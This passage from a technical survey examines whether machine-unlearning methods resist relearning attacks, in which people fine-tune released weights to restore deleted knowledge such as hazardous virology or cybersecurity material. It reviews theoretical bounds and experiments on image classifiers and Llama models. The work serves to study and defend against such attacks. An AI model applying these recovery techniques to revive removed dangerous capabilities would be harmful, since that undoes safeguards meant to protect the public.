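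The disagreement is partly about terminology, since both sides accept that retrained models can produce unwanted content. For work on relearning, Yoon and colleagues' usage seems more helpful because it keeps the retrained model as a baseline. Their standard can also require a model to lose general abilities. If a company trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and then had to unlearn it, Yoon and colleagues would test the unlearned model on new problems, because the deleted data may have improved its general reasoning. The model should keep only as much of that improvement as the retrained model has.

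Yoon and colleagues also recommend recovery tests. If harmless fine-tuning brings back the forgotten content in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, they conclude that some influence of the forget set remains. The test measures resistance relative to the retrained model. A model that had exactly unlearned task 101 would pass it, because the retrained model also needs only one example to learn the task.

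## Mathematical bounds on the cost of relearning itself

To rule out cases like task 101, a developer needs a bound on how much training relearning takes, without reference to a retrained model. Most of the theory describes how quickly fine-tuning converges under idealized conditions. None of the results below proves that reteaching a language model requires a lot of training.

### What a guarantee has to specify

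Let $s(w,Z,T,N)$ be the accuracy on held-out questions after an attacker starts from the published weights $w$ and runs algorithm $T$ on data $Z$ for $N$ steps. The condition for absolute resistance then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[s(w,Z,T,N)]<\tau\quad\text{for all } Z\in\mathcal{Z},\;T\in\mathcal{T},\;N\le N_{\max}.$$

The developer has to choose the permitted data $\mathcal{Z}$, the permitted algorithms $\mathcal{T}$, the budget $N_{\max}$ and the success level $\tau$. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measure resistance by the number of steps an attacker needs to minimize a loss on unsafe data. They exclude attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distill the published one, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs.

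Some exclusion of this kind is unavoidable. An attacker with unlimited data and compute can discard the published weights and train a new model on virus documents from random weights, which the developer's changes can't affect. Reteaching the original model therefore never requires more resources than the least demanding other way to get an equally knowledgeable one, which might be to fine-tune a different public model. So any absolute guarantee is a lower bound on the resources needed for relearning, and the developer doesn't control how high that bound can go.

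Limiting the attacker's data is sometimes enough to guarantee resistance, even if compute is unlimited. Suppose the deleted facts can't be guessed better than chance, like those Deeb and Roger consider, and neither the retain set nor the attacker's data carries any information about them. Exact unlearning then implies absolute resistance, because no attack can average more than 25% on four-option questions. With a certificate of ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, the limit is 27.6%. Skills are harder to protect this way, because examples of a skill usually help the attacker's model answer new questions that require it.

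For these harder cases, researchers have turned to optimization theory, which studies how many steps training takes. Its standard theorems are upper bounds, which prove that training reaches a given loss within some number of steps. These are useful to an attacker, but a developer needs a lower bound, which would prove that reaching that loss takes at least some number of steps.

### Relearning convergence delay

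Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose to measure resistance by the area under the relearning curve. Let $e(t)$ be the model's error on the forget set after an attacker has trained on that set for time $t$, and let $e^{*}$ be the error at the end of training. The relearning convergence delay is

$$\text{RCD}=\int_0^{\infty}\big[e(t)-e^{*}\big]\,dt .$$

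If the error starts 0.8 above its final level and the gap shrinks by 10% with each pass through the data, the delay is about 0.8/0.1 = 8 passes. If the gap shrinks by 1% per pass, the delay is about 80 passes.

In their experiments on image classifiers, Tran and Woo calculate delay by adding up the error over 100 passes of relearning. In one comparison, the retrained model had a delay of 44.91, or an average error of about 45%. A model that had only continued training on the retain set had a delay of 4.32.

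Their theorem assumes a convex loss and an attacker who uses gradient descent. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ be the loss's largest and smallest curvature in any direction at the unlearned weights. If the step size is always one divided by the current largest curvature, and the error is measured by the loss $\mathcal{L}$, then

$$0\;\le\;\text{RCD}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\big(\mathcal{L}(w)-\mathcal{L}^{*}\big).$$

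The ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$ is called the condition number. When it is large, the loss is shaped like a long, narrow valley, and the steep walls force gradient descent to take small steps that make slow progress along the floor. In the proof, each step removes at least a fraction $\lambda_d/\lambda_1$ of the remaining excess loss, and summing the excess loss left after each step gives the bound. The proof also assumes that the condition number never rises during training. If the loss is μ-strongly convex and β-smooth (its curvature always lies between μ and β), the condition number is at most β/μ wherever the attacker starts.

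The theorem sets an upper limit on how long relearning can take, but its lower limit is zero. For example, a model with two weights and the loss $\tfrac12(100w_1^2+w_2^2)$ has a condition number of 100. With a step size of 0.01, if only $w_1$ is wrong, a single step corrects it, and the delay equals the initial excess loss. If only $w_2$ is wrong, the loss falls by 2% per step, and the delay is about 50 times the initial excess loss. The theorem's upper limit is 100 times the initial excess loss in both cases. So a large condition number allows slow relearning but doesn't guarantee it. Tran and Woo describe the upper limit as the effort required to ensure that an attack succeeds.

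Neural networks also violate the assumptions, even the two-weight model $f(x)=abx$. When an attacker trains it to output 1 at $x=1$, every pair of weights with $ab=1$ is a perfect solution. The loss is flat along that curve, so the smallest curvature there is zero and the condition number is infinite. The loss also isn't convex, because its curvature at the starting point $(1,0)$ is negative in one direction. Many larger networks have similar flat directions, because doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the outputs unchanged.

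The delay doesn't specify a success level either. Suppose one model's error stays at 100% for 10 passes and then drops to zero, while another's stays at 10% for 100 passes and then drops to zero. Both have a delay of 10, although the second model answers 90% of questions correctly before any fine-tuning.

In practice, the delay depends on the attacker's choice of algorithm. Tran and Woo designed an unlearning method to delay relearning by raising the loss on the forget set and mixing random noise into the weights. In image classifiers, it greatly delayed relearning by gradient descent while keeping the models accurate. They also tried it on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where relearning required Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight. There, adding both parts of their method to two existing unlearning methods shortened the delay by 3.9% and 4.5%. After relearning,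 the models' images closely resembled those of the original model.

### Making fine-tuning slow on purpose

Other researchers try to build a large condition number into a model before releasing it. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear feature extractor, which turns each input into a new list of numbers. The attacker leaves the extractor fixed and uses gradient descent to train a linear classifier on its outputs. Zheng, Bai and colleagues call the model immunized if the extractor makes the condition number of the harmful task much larger than on the raw inputs, without making the original task harder to train or reducing performance on it.

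Whether such an extractor exists depends on how the two datasets vary. Zheng and colleagues show that if their directions of variation line up perfectly, from the largest to the smallest, no extractor can make the condition number both as large as possible for the harmful task and as small as possible for the original one. This is a serious obstacle for the virus example, since the deleted documents and the retained virology textbooks probably have a lot in common.

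The definition specifies the attacker's data and algorithm precisely, but the attacker it covers is weak. An attacker could instead train on the raw inputs, which avoids the extractor, or solve the classifier's equations directly, which doesn't depend on gradient descent's rate of convergence. The theory covers only linear models, although Zheng and colleagues report that their method also worked on deeper image classifiers.

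Rosati and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods that only slow convergence cannot offer lasting protection against attackers with sufficient knowledge, because the work needed to restore fast fine-tuning grows only linearly with model size. Slowing gradient descent may still keep people from undoing a safeguard by accident.

### Which changes fine-tuning reverses first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* instead examines which of the changes made by unlearning survive an attack. It analyzes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, to find the directions, or components, in which activations on the forget set vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variance, and many minor ones account for the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed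 more than 90% of that change.

Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of component $k$. The paper derives that after $N$ steps of relearning, the share of the change that fine-tuning has reversed is

$$\text{recovery}_k\;\approx\;1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2N},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the model and the attack. If $c\sigma_k^2=0.5$ for a dominant component, five steps reverse 92% of the change. A component with a hundredth of the variance needs about 460 steps to reach 90%, and one with a ten-thousandth needs about 46,000. The number of steps is thus on the order of $1/\sigma_k^2$. Against a budget of 500 steps, only changes to the smallest of these three components would last.

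The researchers used this result to design an unlearning method that concentrates on minor components. They attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 80% of the forget set, then tested it on the rest. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, adding the method to the strongest baseline reduced accuracy after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%. When they excluded 32 middle-ranked or random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy was 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively, which supports the spectral explanation. But adding the method to RMU, which pushes activations toward a random direction, reduced accuracy after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

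One of the formula's two strong assumptions is that the attacker's data share the forget set's structure, with the same main directions and similar variances. If the attacker's data varied strongly along a direction that is minor in the forget set, the formula would predict fast recovery along that direction. The formula therefore doesn't give a lower bound on relearning effort that holds for every choice of data.

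The other assumption is linearization, which treats the activations as a linear function of small changes in the weights. The theory uses a neural tangent kernel to describe training. This kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's response to another. The derivation assumes the kernel stays constant during training, as it would in an infinitely wide network.

Linearization can greatly overstate the number of training steps needed for relearning. Starting from $(a,b)=(0.1,0)$, the model $f(x)=abx$ took 31 steps to pass an output of 0.5. A linearized version reduces the remaining error by 0.1% per step, so it needs 693 steps. As $b$ grows, training also increases $a$, which makes each further change to $b$ more effective. The linearized version keeps that effect fixed at its starting value.

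*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also argues that related data can't reliably rebuild minor components, however long the attacker trains, because these components encode details of individual texts. Let $\rho$ be the share of a component's variance that texts on the same topic have in common. For batches of $B$ examples, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the gradient is on the order of

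$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

With $B=32$, this ratio is about 17 if ρ is 0.9 and 0.6 if ρ is 0.01. It grows with the batch size, so batches of 3,200 would raise the 0.6 to about 5.7. More data could therefore overcome the noise unless ρ is exactly zero. An attacker who has the deleted texts also has their individual details.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) makes the role of the attacker's data explicit for knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent entities such as people and places as lists of numbers used to rank possible facts. Users often keep training these models as new facts arrive, which can bring back deleted facts involving the same entities.

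Their theorem concerns the edit, meaning the difference between the weights before and after unlearning. In a linearized model, suppose that an update uses gradient descent with a small enough step size η to restore the scores of the facts it trains on to their values before the edit. Let $\lambda_k$ measure how strongly a change in direction $k$ affects those scores. After $N$ steps, the share of the edit that remains in that direction is exactly

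$$(1-\eta\lambda_k)^N .$$

After 500 steps, 0.7% of the edit remains if ηλ = 0.01, and 95% remains if ηλ = 0.0001. Any part of the edit that doesn't affect those scores remains in full. This is nearly the same exponential law as in the spectral account, but here $\lambda_k$ comes from the update data rather than from the forget set.

The theorem covers ordinary updates better than attacks because Fazel and colleagues assume that the update contains none of the forgotten facts and was not chosen by looking at the released model. An attacker who trains on a deleted fact acts directly on the direction that determines that fact's score.

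A model can relearn deleted facts even when the unlearning edit survives completely. A retrained model has no edit to undo, yet in these experiments retrained models also recovered some deleted facts by inferring them from the remaining graph. Fazel and colleagues therefore subtract the retrained model's gain from the unlearned model's. On one standard dataset and model type, this excess recovery was 76% of the erased knowledge for the strongest existing method and 38% for their method, which chooses edits that the predicted update will reverse least.

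A similar theory may explain why harmless text revives unlearned knowledge in language models. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that text on a related topic can be more strongly coupled, through the tangent kernel, to answers that contain the deleted knowledge than to answers that don't. Training on that text would then make the deleted answers more likely, even if the text contained none of them. The analysis covers knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, not in pretraining, when the model in the virus example would have learned its dangerous material.

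### How direct bounds relate to certificates

*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping knowledge out of models, connects the two kinds of guarantee. It bounds how much knowledge someone can recover through a limited change to the weights, then extends the bound to models produced by certified unlearning.

Post-processing makes such an extension possible. Let $h(w)$ be the highest accuracy of any model whose weights lie within distance $r$ of $w$. Since $h(w)$ depends only on $w$, the earlier bounds on average accuracy apply to it. If $h(w)$ averages 28% for retrained models, a certificate with ε = 0.1 and negligible δ keeps its average below 31% for unlearned ones.

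A limit on distance covers every dataset and algorithm that keeps the attacker within it. But distance is a poor measure of how much training an attacker needs. If each gradient has length 1, an attacker with a step size of 0.001 needs at least 400 steps to move 0.4 away from the published weights, while 40 steps can be enough with a step size of 0.01.

The table compares the attackers that each result covers.

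| Result | Attacker's data | Attacker's algorithm | What the result limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate on the weights | Any | Any | Difference from the retrained model |
| Exact unlearning of independent facts | Any data independent of the answers | Any | Accuracy, which stays at chance |
| Tran and Woo | The forget set | Gradient descent on a convex loss | The longest possible delay |
| Zheng and colleagues | One harmful dataset | Gradient descent on a linear classifier | Condition number compared with raw inputs |
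| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Data structured like the forget set | Fine-tuning in a linearized model | Approximate speed at which changes reverse |
| Fazel and colleagues | Facts other than the deleted ones | Gradient descent in a linearized model | Share of the edit that survives |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any | Any that changes the weights by a limited amount | Knowledge recovered nearby |

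A certificate covers far more attackers than the optimization results do, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. But it doesn't guarantee that relearning takes any minimum effort, as task 101 shows. The reverse implication also fails, because a developer could make a model much harder to reteach than the retrained one. Such a model couldn't have a tight certificate, since certification limits how much a model can resist relearning.

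A certificate can extend a lower bound on relearning effort from the retrained model to the unlearned one, but the developer would first have to prove that bound for the retrained model. For the virus documents, the proof would have to account for everything the retain set teaches about virology and laboratory work. The optimization results above either leave out the retain set's contribution or reduce it to a curvature or a kernel that the developer would have to measure.

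## Experiments that fine-tune unlearned and retrained models side by side

The post-processing proof implies that, when fine-tuned, an exactly unlearned model relearns at the same speed on average as the retrained model. Most practical unlearning methods have no such proof, so researchers have to compare the relearning speeds experimentally. They train one model on all the data and another on the retain set alone, apply an unlearning method to the first, and then fine-tune the unlearned and retrained models in the same way.

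Fine-tuning unlearned and retrained models side by side tests how well the unlearned model resists relearning relative to the retrained one, and only under the attacks tried. But the retrained model's own recovery also shows how hard relearning was for that dataset and attack. These experiments require retraining a model, so most use small networks. The unlearning methods they test are all approximate and uncertified.

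### Recovery without any deleted images

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They chose 500 of the 5,000 airplane images as the forget set. After applying each unlearning method, they fine-tuned the model for 10 passes on the retain set, sometimes adding 10 or 100 images from the forget set, and measured accuracy on the forget-set images not used in fine-tuning. They judged the methods by their relative resistance to relearning.

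The result depends heavily on which airplanes are in the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues ranked images by a published consistency score, which is high for images that models tend to classify correctly without having trained on them. If the forget set consists of typical, high-scoring airplanes, the retrained model already classifies nearly all of them correctly and has almost nothing to relearn. Randomly chosen airplanes give almost the same result, because most airplanes are typical. The researchers therefore concentrated on atypical airplanes, fewer than half of which the retrained model classifies correctly. In Feldman's terms, a model has to memorize many of these images to get them right.

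Fine-tuning on the retain set alone barely changed the retrained model's accuracy on the atypical airplanes. Several unlearned models started near the same accuracy, around 50%, but rose to nearly 100%. The methods that failed in this way included SCRUB, which trains a model to make predictions on the forget set that differ from its earlier ones, and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the model's internal activations on those images away from their old values. They also included random relabeling, which trains the model on the forget images with random labels.

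The attacker showed these models no deleted images, so they can't have relearned the airplanes from those images. The retain set can't explain the recovery either, since it did not help the retrained model. The information must have stayed in the weights. A certificate with ε = 0.1 and negligible δ would have limited average accuracy after this attack to about 55%. If a method's models recover to 98% on average while retrained models stay at 50%, the method cannot satisfy any certificate with δ = 0 and ε below log 25 (about 3.2).

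Adding deleted images to the attack helped the retrained model slightly when the forget set was all airplanes, but not when it contained atypical images from all ten classes. A model apparently learns something about unusual airplanes from other unusual airplanes, but not about unusual images from other classes, such as frogs.

The attack also worked somewhat better with the original training data than with only similar data. In a test with SCRUB, the researchers replaced the retain set with test photographs that the model had never trained on. Fine-tuning still restored the model's knowledge of the deleted images, but less completely, especially when the attack included few or none of them.

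At this scale, the failed methods also saved little time. Each took about 2.5 hours, while training a model from scratch took about 3 hours, and doing that on the retain set would have been exact unlearning. The method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which was designed to withstand fine-tuning, took about 9 hours and added no resistance.

### How far the weights move, and which ones

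Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods had left the weights too close to the original model's. They measured the distance directly and also tested linear mode connectivity. For this test, they mixed the original weights $w_0$ and the unlearned weights $w_1$ in varying proportions,

$$w(t)=(1-t)\,w_0+t\,w_1,$$

and measured the accuracy of the model at each $t$ between 0 and 1. With SCRUB, accuracy stayed high all the way along the line. Between the original and retrained models it collapsed in the middle, even though both had started training from the same random weights. Methods that resisted relearning better, such as fine-tuning on the retain set while shrinking the weights, also had a collapse in the middle and had moved further from the original. Of the two measures, distance predicted resistance more reliably.

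The researchers then designed methods that move the weights further from the original model. One adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. Another adds a term to the training objective that rewards distance from the original model. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on test images. When the researchers reused the same settings on a network with about twice as many weights, the second method became vulnerable again.

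The noisy method resembles the certified fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, but it has no certificate. By the rule for Gaussian noise, a standard deviation of 0.02 can mask a distance of only about 0.002 between two networks at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, and the original and retrained networks are certainly much further apart. The method's resistance has therefore been shown only experimentally, against particular attacks.

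Some of the theoretical guarantees bound a model's distance to the retrained model, and a model can move far from the original without getting any closer to the retrained one. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether distance from the original still predicts resistance to relearning in language models. They used Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They measured recovery by extraction strength, where a value of 0.1 means that the model completes an answer exactly only when given the first 90% of it.

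Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and the rise in extraction strength after an attack was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models which had moved further always regained less. In the larger Llama it was only −0.17. When the researchers left out their own unlearning method, it became +0.13, so models that had moved further tended slightly to regain more.

They also added random noise to a model with 14 billion weights, moving its weights almost as far as their own unlearning method did. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The noise removed little knowledge, so an attack had little to restore, and anyone who measured only distance and recovery would have thought the model robust. This case doesn't contradict Siddiqui and colleagues, who mostly compared models that had at least appeared to forget. The correlations are better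 evidence against distance as a general predictor.

Chen and colleagues propose looking at which weights moved. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight $W_{ij}$ is proportional to $x_j$, the activity of the input it multiplies. If that input is nearly silent on the attacker's data, fine-tuning hardly changes the weight. An edit to a weight that is active on the forget set but quiet on the retain set should therefore survive fine-tuning on retained data. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the average size of input $j$ on forget and retain text, and let $D_{ij}$ be the squared change that unlearning made to each weight. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

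$$\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D),\qquad \mathcal F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad \mathcal R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}.$$

The cosine is large when the biggest changes fall on the weights with the biggest entries in $\mathcal F$ or $\mathcal R$. This score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery, or −0.74 with the researchers' own method excluded. The argument for the score weakens if the attacker has the deleted text, because that text activates the quiet inputs. However, the correlations come from an attack that did use deleted text. The score also barely distinguishes among methods that change all the weights a little, including most of the popular ones.

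The unlearning method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea sets selected weights to zero. In the smaller Llama, average extraction strength after three kinds of attack was 0.085, compared with 0.203 for the best existing method and 0.072 for the retrained model, which regained slightly less. But most of the gain in resistance came with a large loss of usefulness, as the model scored 0.384 on retained knowledge before the attacks, while the retrained model scored 0.596.

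### Identical answers from old and new weights

The two-weight model $f(x)=abx$ shows that equal outputs needn't mean equal relearning, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports a corresponding experiment on language models. The researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a retrained model on the English alone. They then trained the original model to reproduce the retrained model's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. The difference between the two models' probabilities fell almost to zero.

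A third model, starting from random weights, was also trained to imitate the retrained model. This is distillation, with the retrained model as the teacher and the two imitating models as students. After training, all three models behaved almost identically, so tests of their answers would hardly have distinguished them.

The attack was 500 steps of fine-tuning on Korean, or about 8 million tokens. The researchers repeated it with ten learning rates and took the most damaging result at each point, so a badly tuned attack can't explain the outcome. The student that started from the original model's weights relearned Korean much faster than the retrained model, while the one that started from random weights relearned it at about the retrained model's speed.

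The two students had the same teacher, text and objective and differed mainly in their starting weights, so the fast relearning must come from something the original weights retained when the model's outputs changed. The result was the same for a model with 300 million weights that could do all four arithmetic operations and was trained to unlearn multiplication and division. For arithmetic, the researchers replaced the deleted problems with extra English text when they trained the comparison model, so it isn't strictly a retrained model. This probably matters little, because both students imitated that same model and only one of them relearned quickly.

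### Discarding or damaging the old weights

A developer who already has a retrained model has no need to distill it, so the more useful finding is that an ordinary unlearned model can also serve as the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* used three standard unlearning methods to suppress either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized student. One method reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Its student relearned much more slowly than the suppressed model, and some students relearned almost as slowly as the retrained model.

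Distillation helps because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. If an ability no longer affects those outputs, training doesn't push the student to develop the weights that support it. In the two-weight example, a student that starts at (0.1, 0) already matches a teacher at (1, 0), so it never acquires the large first weight that let the teacher relearn quickly.

A student distilled from a poor teacher also performs poorly, though. After unlearning with RMU, the arithmetic teacher had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 7% on the operations it was supposed to lose. Distillation still improved resistance, but by less. Distillation also gives no certificate, because the teacher's weights came from a model that had trained on the forget set, and the teacher's outputs could carry traces of that training that a fixed set of attacks would miss.

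Distilling into random weights takes as many training steps as the original pretraining, so it saves no time over retraining, but it requires less labeling. To retrain, a developer has to find every document on the topic. The unlearning methods in these experiments needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and distillation needed none. This helps when the boundary of a topic is hard to draw or when copies of the deleted material may remain in the retain set.

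To reduce the amount of training, the researchers start the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead of from random weights:

$$w_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N .$$

Here $N$ is a fresh set of random weights, α controls how much the old weights shrink, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6, every old weight shrinks to 40% of its value. The student then imitates the suppressed model until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the retained tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once.

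More damage made the models more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than the amount of shrinking. Repairing a model after α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest setting, the students matched the retrained model's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining.

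Those savings may not carry over to larger models. The researchers also tried the method on Gemma 2 2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens. They had the resources to distill on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of that number. The table shows the model's accuracy after repair on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%.

| Share of the old weights removed (α) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
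|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.25, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers attribute the lack of a clear advantage to the short repair phase, which is plausible given how much data the small models needed. They had no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous material, so they couldn't measure how close the method came to relative resistance.

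### Traces in the internal representations

The experiment with two students shows that old weights can hide an ability, but not where in the network they hide it. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, looked in the last layer before the output, where a classifier represents each image as a list of numbers $h$. The output is $Wh$ for some matrix $W$. If $Wz=0$ for some nonzero list $z$, adding $z$ to the representation of every forgotten image changes those representations but none of the outputs. Two models can therefore agree on every output even if one has a visible trace of the forgotten images one layer earlier.

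To test whether such traces occur in practice, they removed the airplane class from ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the results with ten retrained models. Using ten improves on most of this literature, because retrained models differ from one another. Their main measure, centered kernel alignment, compares how two models arrange the same images relative to one another, and equals 1 when the arrangements are identical. On the forgotten images, pairs of retrained models mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84. Models from all seven unlearning methods scored below that range, including several that classified no airplanes correctly.

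Yong and colleagues also froze each model and trained a new linear output layer on all ten classes, including airplanes. If this probe recognizes airplanes well, the frozen representations still separate airplanes from other images. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on five airplane images and counted the passes through those images before accuracy on unseen airplanes reached 90%. The table compares the retrained models with four of the methods. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, POUR-D alters the representations directly, and Amnesiac trains on wrong labels.

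| Model | Similarity to retrained models on airplanes | Airplanes the probe recognizes | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 45% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 75% | 0 of 3 | not reached | not reached |

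SSD and POUR-D clearly fail the relative standard on this attack. Their models relearned airplanes sooner than any retrained model and stayed much more accurate on everything else. SCRUB also recovered very quickly, but this is weaker evidence that it retained information about airplanes, because its accuracy on the other nine classes was zero. The attack had probably trained it to label almost everything an airplane, which would give 90% accuracy on airplanes even if the model had no information about them. The retrained models also lost much of their accuracy on other classes, so part of their recovery may have the same cause.

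The measures of representation don't predict the speed of relearning. SCRUB was almost indistinguishable from retraining on the probe, yet it reached 90% soonest. Amnesiac's representations were the least like a retrained model's, and its probe still recognized three quarters of the airplanes, but it never recovered within the budget. Three runs per method are too few to say much about any one method. Still, a trace in the representations seems to be better evidence that a model differs from a retrained one than that an attacker can exploit the difference.

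Amnesiac's success also shows how much resistance to relearning depends on the attack. Random relabeling was among the worst methods when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on the retain set, while Amnesiac, a similar method, withstood fine-tuning on five deleted images. The forget sets also differed, so the two results don't conflict, but no one could have predicted either from the other.

### How easily the retrained models relearned

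An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than the retrained one. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) trained small image generators on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and celebrity portraits (CelebA), then removed one class from each, the digit 1 and male faces. The method, also called UNO, keeps training on the retain set while pushing the gradients for retained and forgotten data toward right angles, so that learning from one has less effect on the other. They compared it with a faster variant and several earlier methods.

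Mandal and Gottwald attacked each model by fine-tuning it for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images. They then generated 128 images from each model, counted those from the forgotten class, and divided each model's increase in that count by the retrained model's. The ratio was between 0.26 and 0.29 for the four methods that had kept the digits legible, so these models recovered far less than the retrained one. On faces, the ratio for the same four methods was between 1.33 and 1.53, so those models recovered considerably more than the retrained one.

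These figures come from a single attack on each model. The gap on faces is too large to be sampling error from the 128 images, but it could change with a different set of 20 training images or another training run. Even so, the difference between the datasets is a reason not to call any of these methods resistant in general.

Mandal and Gottwald take the result on digits as evidence that the model had really unlearned the digit 1. The model does satisfy the relative standard on this attack, but it relearns much more slowly than the retrained model, so the two aren't equivalent. The unlearning procedure may have suppressed the digit instead of removing its influence.

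The published ratios also make it possible to work out how much the retrained models resisted relearning in absolute terms. With 128 images per model, the digit ratios can all be correct only if the retrained model's count rose by 111 images, and the face ratios only if it rose by 70. A generator that had never trained on the digit 1 therefore went from producing almost no 1s to producing them about 87% of the time after 50 steps on 20 examples. For male faces, the retrained model's share rose by about 55 percentage points.

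These numbers allow an estimate of how far the unlearned digit generators were from equivalence. UNO's count rose by about 30 images, or 23 percentage points. If both models started at zero and these figures were averages over many runs, any certificate with δ = 0 would need an ε of at least 1.7.

The retrained classifiers of Yong and colleagues were not much harder to teach. Seven of the ten needed five photographs to reach 90% accuracy on a class they had never trained on. Like the model that had exactly unlearned task 101, they already had most of the skills needed to learn what they lacked. Those skills came from retained data, since the classifiers had trained on the nine other classes and started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs.

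Chen and colleagues got the opposite result with invented biographies. They ran the same attacks on retrained Llama models as on their unlearned ones, including one pass of fine-tuning on the deleted question-and-answer pairs. The table gives extraction strength before and after two of the attacks, averaged over forget sets of different sizes.

| Model | Before the attack | After one pass through the forget set | After one pass through all the data |
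|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, retrained | 0.064 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Llama 1B, unlearned with RMU | 0.105 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3B, retrained | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3B, unlearned with RMU | 0.054 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

Before the attack, the larger RMU model seemed to contain less information about the deleted authors than the retrained model. Afterward, it could complete a typical answer when given the first quarter. The retrained models barely changed, even though the attacker had the exact answers, and under these attacks they would meet any absolute threshold above 0.085.

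That threshold applies only to a limited attack, which fine-tuned on the forget set for about 50 steps at a low learning rate. The original models had learned these biographies through fine-tuning, so a longer attack would presumably teach them to the retrained models too. But the retain set gave an attacker little help, since one invented author's biography contains almost no information about another's. Neither dataset shows whether virus engineering is more like the biographies or the airplanes, which a biosecurity official would want to know.

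## Experiments on language models pretrained without the target data

Retrained models quickly learned to recognize airplanes but barely relearned invented biographies. Four research teams have removed a broader topic from the data, pretrained a language model on the rest, and then fine-tuned it on that topic. The models in one study resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a model in another caught up with one trained on the full data in two or three steps.

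### How closely filtering matches exact unlearning

If the forget set is the documents the filter removed, a model pretrained on the rest is a retrained model. Attacking it therefore measures $\Phi$, the retrained model's average result under attack, which a certificate takes as given.

But the biosecurity official wants to remove a topic, and no filter removes exactly the documents on a topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter discards every document that contains at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ranked web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked pages, which made up a fifth of the text. On test data, this caught 99% of the medical documents, but fewer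 than half of the documents it removed were medical. A threshold that balanced the two kinds of error would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data.

Documents on other subjects can also contain material on the target topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a classifier that marked 18% of documents as medical. Only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so most of the documents that passed the filter still had some. About half of the tokens in the removed documents weren't medical.

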